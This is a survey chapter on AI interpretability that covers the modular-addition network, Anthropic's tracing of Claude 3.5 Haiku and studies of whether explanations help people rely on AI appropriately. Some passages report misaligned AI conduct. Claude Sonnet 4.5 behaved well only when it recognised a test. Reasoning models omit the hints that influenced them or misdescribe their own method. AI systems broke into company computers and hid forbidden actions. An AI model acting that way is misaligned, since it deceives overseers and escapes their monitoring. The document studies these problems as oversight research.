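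In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel instead distinguished between knowing the algorithm a program follows, knowing the code that carries it out, and knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For decades, people knew ELIZA's algorithm without having its code. Anyone can now read much of X's code, but outsiders cannot see what ran when the company ranked a given post. An engineer who knew all the software behind the Qwen model that gave 80 answers to one request would still need a record of each run to explain its answer.

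| What a person can follow | Office worker's spam filter | Chatbot with trillions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every calculation for one input (simulatability) | Yes | No |
| The meaning of each part (decomposability) | Yes | For some parts |
| Why training succeeds (algorithmic transparency) | Yes | Only partly |
| The algorithm | Yes | In fragments |
| The code | Yes | Yes, for engineers with access |
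| A particular run | Yes | Only with detailed records |

A chatbot's engineers can have all its code and still not know what algorithm it uses for a task such as arithmetic, because the algorithm is in the weights.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people who make serious decisions about others should use models they can follow from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued against the usual alternative of using a complicated model and adding a simpler explanation of it. If the explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model. If it matched in 90% of cases, it would be wrong in the other 10%, and a person the model had turned down could not tell whether the explanation was right in their case.

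Rudin argues that a simple model need not be less accurate, as many researchers assume it must be, when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments. Many different models often do about equally well on such data, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

One of her examples concerns COMPAS, the secret program that scored Eric Loomis. An automatic search found a short list of rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On the records from the Florida county that ProPublica studied, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check them in a minute, see that they count youth and sex against people,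 and argue that a court should not do so.

Reading a model's rules can reveal dangers that an accuracy test misses. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a test on past records would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive. A doctor who could read the rule would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

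The usual reply to Rudin is that no model simple enough to follow can do what a language model does. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that researchers had made some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but that they saw no sign of the methods becoming efficient enough for the most advanced systems. This reply works well for chatbots and coding agents. It does not help a lender or a court that buys a complicated model to process a dozen columns of data, the kind of purchase Rudin's argument fits best. Such a buyer should at least have tried a short list of rules first.

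### Learning from a model without seeing inside it

Scientists often want to understand the world more than the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan argued that they can sometimes use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how the model works inside. To do this, they need evidence that links the model to the phenomenon. She calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty".

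Sullivan compares a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions with the one that Wang and Kosinski used to predict sexual orientation from faces. Both are large neural networks that nobody can follow in detail. Doctors already had a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so the first model can help them learn which lesions are dangerous. Wang and Kosinski had little independent evidence for the biological link they suggested, and their network might have been responding to grooming or poses. By her argument, the second model therefore teaches less about its subject, and publishing all of its weights would not supply the missing evidence.

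According to Sullivan, scientists still need some general idea of what the model responds to, since they would learn nothing about skin from a skin-cancer model that reacted to the ruler in the photograph. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart have objected that anyone who wants to explain a phenomenon with a model must also understand the model.

This disagreement is partly about what people want to learn. AlphaFold 2's success in a blind contest is good evidence that its predicted shapes are close to the real ones, so a biologist can use it to learn a protein's shape. Learning why the protein folds that way is harder, and the prediction alone is not enough. Sullivan's argument also doesn't help someone worried about the model itself, such as an engineer who wants to know whether a chatbot will behave differently when nobody is watching.

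### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer a model by working out its method from its weights and internal activity. The best-known complete example is a small network that adds numbers.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a neural network to add modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 60 + 70 gives 17 because 130 is one full turn plus 17. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, but with only one layer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest.

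At first the network memorised the training sums and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had not trained on climbed to nearly 100%, because it had learned a method that nobody had programmed into it.

When the researchers examined the weights, they found waves. The network had placed the numbers around several circles. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle, which are the point's two coordinates. According to Nanda and colleagues, it then combines the coordinates of a and b using a formula from school trigonometry,

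cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

together with the matching formula for the sine. The result is the position of a + b on the circle. The last part of the network compares this position with that of every possible answer c, and gives each answer the score

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The network then picks the answer with the highest score. The real network gives some of the five frequencies more weight than others, but the calculation works the same way if they all count equally.

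For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For a wrong answer, every cosine is less than 1, because 113 is a prime number and k(a + b − c) cannot be a multiple of it. The table shows this calculation for 60 + 70, using the right answer, 17, and two wrong ones.

| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 25 | c = 33 |
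|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

A single frequency would not reliably identify the right answer. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one, and a little noise in the network could reverse the order. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a circle with a higher frequency separates neighbouring answers more sharply but also produces several peaks, so answers far from the right one score well too. These false peaks fall in different places for different frequencies, so when the network adds the five waves, their peaks all coincide only at the right answer. Of the 112 wrong answers to 60 + 70, none scores higher than the answer 33, whose score is little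 more than half that of the right answer, 17.

### Testing the account by removing parts

Finding waves in a network does not prove that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account with ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring how its error changes.

They began with the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. For 433 of them, a short formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with the formulas' values, the network's error rose by only 3%, and it got no more addition problems wrong.

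They then removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise, some of it perhaps left over from when the network was memorising.

The most drastic test was of the connection between the neurons and the scores. According to the account, only ten patterns of neuron activity matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten patterns halved the error. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

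These tests are much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights alone, because a wrong explanation would probably have failed at least one of them. The explanation also helped account for the sudden jump in test accuracy. Knowing which frequencies to look for, the researchers checked earlier stages of training and found that the network had begun to develop its circular method after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before the jump. Accuracy on new sums improved only when training had removed the memorised answers.

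The network has more than 200,000 weights, so it fails Lipton's test of simulatability. The description that Nanda and colleagues extracted from it passes, because a student with a calculator can use that description to work out the network's answer to any sum.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can get the same sums right by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained networks to add modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. Some of their networks also put the numbers on circles, but appeared to use another method, which they named the "Pizza".

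The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Transformers can do this in their attention layer, where the weight given to each part of the input depends on the input itself. Zhong and colleagues kept the attention in some networks the same for every input. These networks could easily add the two points but had no straightforward way to multiply their coordinates.

The networks could still find the sum from the midpoint between a and b. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5, because both pairs add up to 6. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which thin slice of the pizza it is in.

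The method has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre. The sums are 8 and 10, but the midpoints are identical. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but some pairs come close, and the network is less sure of their sums. Its score for an answer is the Clock's score on that circle multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

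|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another. One network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with only its main circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues used this extra factor to tell the methods apart. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with normal attention, the scores for right answers did not depend on the distance between the two numbers. They concluded that small changes in a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task.

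Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind, and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The Clock would have kept the points on the rim. After examining many more networks, they concluded that both designs use essentially the same method and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise in practice.

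If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Nanda and colleagues also misdescribed the middle of the calculation when they modelled the neurons with formulas that multiply waves in a by waves in b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already suggested that networks of different designs share one method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that it found the first layer of neurons receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b.

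The ablations could easily have missed this. Both methods use the same circles and frequencies, so removing a frequency would damage either one. A formula with products can also fit a neuron that only adds its inputs and sets negative results to zero, because that cut-off creates something close to a product. Nanda and colleagues' account of where the network puts the numbers and which frequencies determine the answer has held up much better than their account of the step in between. Although the network only does addition, specialists were still revising their account of that step nearly three years later.

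In a related case with the opposite result, a network that had seemed messy turned out to be orderly. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found dozens of frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3. For instance, 81 is 3^4 and 7 is 3^8, so their product is 3^12, which is 2. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents, and once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they again found a few clean frequencies. A network that specialists call unreadable may only seem so because of the tools they used to analyze it.

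### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A chatbot is trained to do more than add, so its arithmetic is harder to isolate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, studies the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and uses the sum 36 + 59 as one of its examples.

The researchers could not interpret the model's neurons directly, so they trained a stand-in for parts of the model. It was built from a much larger number of components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is easier to label than a neuron because it tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

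They found two main paths that run side by side. One combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get a rough answer of around 92, roughly between 88 and 97. The other works out the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These features make an answer ending in 5 more likely, much as a person might remember from a table that 6 + 9 is 15. The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

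When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the traced calculation corresponded to carrying. The model had learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, but it had learned to add by whatever means reduced its errors. The method it described does give 95, but the description was not a faithful explanation, meaning one that states what actually caused the output.

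The example is good evidence that a chatbot's report about itself can differ from what it does, but little evidence of how often this happens. The model in the example also answered immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working first may actually use it to reach an answer.

Anthropic's account of how its model adds 36 and 59 is less complete than the account of the 113-hour adder. The stand-in only approximates the real model, and some of the calculation is missing from the trace. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They checked important parts of their findings by suppressing or boosting features in the real model, which is a form of ablation. But they explained how the model handled particular prompts, whereas Nanda and colleagues could test their formula on all 12,769 sums.

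### DeepMind's turn to practical goals

Nanda, who led the work on the small adding network, no longer expects researchers to reverse-engineer a large model in the same way. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, wrote that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team would instead choose practical safety problems and judge each method by whether it helped solve them.

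Their case rests partly on several obstacles. Researchers had come to believe that networks use superposition, storing more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The main remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few meaningful features. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but the reconstructions kept losing some of the original activity. When a researcher removes one part of a large model (ablation), other parts may compensate, so the result is less clear than it was in the small network. Current models also act over many steps, using tools and choosing words partly at random, which makes a full account much longer.

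The other part is an example in which very little understanding was enough. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one pattern from the other, then repeated the tests with the difference removed from the model's activity. Bad behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda stressed that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

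The DeepMind team counts researchers as understanding a model if they can make predictions that could turn out wrong but come true. In one exercise the team recommends, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers try to find it. The exercise is demanding and has a known right answer, which most explanations of large models lack. But such tests cover only what the researchers thought to ask about, so a team could pass many of them and still miss a behaviour that nobody had predicted. The Sonnet experiment is also limited, because removing a pattern from a model may change more than its belief that it is in a test. The team acknowledges that such side effects are hard to rule out.

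Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what use their theories would be, and that asking every project for a practical benefit steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between the pragmatists and researchers such as Leo Gao, who still want a full account of networks from the bottom up.

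### Cammarata's case that neurons are legible

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that full understanding had looked hopeless because of a mistaken belief that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He had helped to spread that belief. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a concept for cars seemed to be spread over neurons for dogs. He now says they misread it, because no later part of the network put the concept back together.

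His new evidence comes partly from retraining that network, InceptionV1. When he and others first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions did not mix unrelated things together, but a small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one had many for different kinds.

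Cammarata then turned to language models. In 2023, Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the typical neuron scored 0. In Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He cannot yet explain the other 2% to 4%. He thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one job that gradually expanded. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

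Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. He calls the language-model figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job and on whether the rater includes a neuron's weaker responses. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He has examined only small samples closely. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work while OpenAI and Goodfire were discussing a possible acquisition or partnership. Goodfire therefore has a commercial reason to want the hypothesis to be right.

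The main evidence against Cammarata's view is from 2022, when Anthropic researchers showed that small networks built for the purpose use superposition when they have more concepts to store than neurons. Cammarata can answer that a network capable of superposition may not use it much in practice, and his retrained image model supports this. His case would be more convincing if independent researchers labelled a random sample of neurons and used the labels to predict how each would respond to new text.

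Even if the labels are right, they satisfy only part of Lipton's second test. In the adding network, for example, researchers could assign nearly every neuron to one frequency. Both sides of the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza accept those frequencies but disagree about how the neurons work together. A language model has far more ways to combine its parts. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in the layers that correspond to the adding network's 512, so an unexplained share of 2% to 4% would amount to tens of thousands. If Cammarata's result holds, researchers could study the model's own neurons without training a second network to interpret them, which would remove one of the obstacles on the DeepMind team's list.

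### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team had pursued complete explanation longer than DeepMind's. On its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team introduces its research by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

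Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than Cammarata's question of whether neurons are legible. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also broken into real companies' computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to find out quickly what the model was responding to when it acted.

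A complete explanation of a model would answer such questions, but has proved difficult to produce. The team is having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses some of them to monitor its models in use. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A translation can read well and still be wrong, as Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was, and most models are harder to check than one that adds two numbers. One way to measure the tools' errors is to test them on models with deliberately hidden goals, because the people who planted the goal know what a correct translation should reveal.

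## Whether explanations make people trust the right outputs

People often want an explanation so they can tell a model's good outputs from its bad ones. Appropriate reliance means following an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can persuade people without helping them do this. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people a model that is sometimes wrong, with or without explanations, and recording which outputs they follow.

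### How to measure appropriate reliance

Suppose a model classifies 100 insurance claims as valid or invalid, and gets 80 of them right. One group of clerks sees only the model's answers, while a second group also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
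| Gap between the two rates | 27.5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| All answers followed | 82 | 93 |
| Good decisions about whether to follow | 70 + 8 = 78 | 76 + 3 = 79 |

The explanations raised trust. The second group, which saw them, followed 93 answers, compared with 82 in the first group. But the gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones was smaller in the second group, so that group was worse at telling the two apart. Someone who follows every answer, or none, has a gap of zero.

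The last row of the table could hide this problem. Good decisions rose by one because the model is usually right, so clerks who follow it more often tend to score better even if they choose the extra cases at random. A clerk who followed all 100 answers would make 80 good decisions. With explanations, the clerks followed six more right answers and five more wrong ones. If following a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, they were better off without the explanations.

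*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that combined several kinds of data. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, and they warn against inferring this from the increases.

Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust a system, but the answers may not match what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less when they used the tool, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly.

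### Simple models and opaque ones

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people correct a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the spam filter. It used either eight facts about each apartment or only two, the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions.

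In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so by Lipton's test of simulatability they understood it best. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the opaque eight-fact model. Everyone's estimates for ordinary apartments would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the model's weights could have worked out why, yet they stayed closer to its price than people who could not see them.

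The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. When participants estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The note helped by telling people which case to worry about, which they hadn't worked out from the weights.

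Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. Participants would have done best by always accepting the model's answer, so an explanation that made them accept it more often would have looked helpful even if it contained no useful information.

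Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The tasks were judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant change.

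This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to doubt it.

### Empty explanations and detailed ones

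The mere presence of an explanation may reassure people. In one experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when told that the person was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed.

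Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got explanations that covered calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

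Groups of ten are too small to give a conclusive answer, and all the participants had a background in information technology. The app was a mock-up with recommendations the researchers had fixed in advance, so the fuller explanations were not genuine.

Other studies suggest that people do not accept just any explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with bogus explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. This distrust was partly unwarranted, because a model can be right for reasons that look odd to a person.

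Too much detail may also reduce trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students on an online course who marked one another's essays. Software adjusted the marks to allow for harsh or lenient markers. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third saw the grade, the description and the original marks. The table gives the students' average trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6.

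| | Grade only | Grade and method | Grade, method and original marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concluded that designers should provide a moderate amount of information. That is reasonable advice if the goal is for disappointed students to trust their grades, but the experiment did not test whether the grades deserved that trust. A student who saw that the original markers had disagreed widely would have had good reason to trust the grade less. The sample was also small once divided into six groups.

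### Whether an explanation depends on the model

An explanation cannot help people judge a model if it would look the same for a different one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. They replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, and drew the maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explained how the trained network recognised one should change when the weights are replaced.

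Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any picture without using a trained model. People would probably find such a map convincing, since they would look at the outline of a bird themselves. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

With some methods, the bird was still visible in the maps after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the maps no longer agreed on which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. This matters because an explanation that showed only the size of each weight, and not its sign, would be identical for the two spam filters, which make opposite decisions.

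*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's result depends on the task. Its experiments used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation also produced maps that clearly differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the bird is often the most prominent object, so a trained and an untrained network may both appear to respond to it. Failing the original test is therefore a warning about a method but does not prove it useless.

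Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a newer kind of image model. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still misrepresent how the network uses them.

Specialists can misread even an accurate explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use standard tools to examine a model that predicted people's incomes. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling gaps in the records. The charts correctly showed a spike at 38. Four of the 11 questioned it, but one participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

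On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of seven. In a follow-up survey of 197 people, about half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the labels, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but few voiced any suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use. Kaur and colleagues did not test a comparison group without the tools, so their results do not show whether the tools helped or hindered data scientists in finding problems.

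### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a confident paragraph in support of any answer, right or wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling which ones were right.

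The researchers measured this ability by picking a right answer and a wrong one at random and checking whether the person had given the right one a higher probability. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. People succeeded 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement of how sure the model was, which was not a meaningful difference. The models' own probabilities for their answers succeeded 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out most of the useful information about which answers to doubt.

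*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 320 people predicted either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and most also saw explanations that it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles made people's decisions more accurate than seeing the prediction alone, but the explanations made people follow GPT-4o more, whether its predictions were right or wrong.

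*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The 125 participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong.

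| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read written reasoning accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so the gap between the two widened as much as it did with two-sided arguments. The researchers nevertheless conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided arguments genuinely help. Those arguments did best at making people reject wrong answers, reducing the share accepted from 54.2% to 46.9%.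 But each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so that fall could easily be due to chance.

The participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83% of ratings favourable, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek R1's own written reasoning. But a different model wrote those arguments after R1 had answered. So people's sense that they understand how an answer came about is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful.

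People may have benefited from the written reasoning even when they found it unhelpful. In those cases they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% of them correctly, compared with 87% accepted and 56% judged correctly when they found the reasoning helpful. Muddled reasoning may be a useful warning sign, and training the model to write more smoothly would remove that warning.

### What written reasoning leaves out

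A model's written reasoning can omit or misstate what led to its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1 when it had used a different method. Researchers can measure omissions by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions for which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

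Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested option when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

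These rates apply to planted hints and to models from early 2025. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for ordinary questions, because nobody has a full list of what influenced an ordinary answer. A model that leaves out a hint may still have used some of the steps it wrote down. Users may see even less of the reasoning than the researchers did, because Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show customers only summaries of it.

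Omissions in an explanation matter less to someone who can check each step of a solution than to a rejected borrower who suspects that their postcode counted against them. The same is true of omissions in a chatbot's reply when a user asks why it gave an answer.

### Where explanations have helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations. In one of its experiments, 80 people answered LSAT logic questions with help from a version of ChatGPT that was right on 60% of them. The researchers counted a wrong ChatGPT answer as corrected only if the person rejected it and chose the right one.

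| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| An explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved both rates. People who read them reached a final accuracy of about 72.5% (0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5%), which was better than the AI alone. But they failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, and each group had only 20 members.

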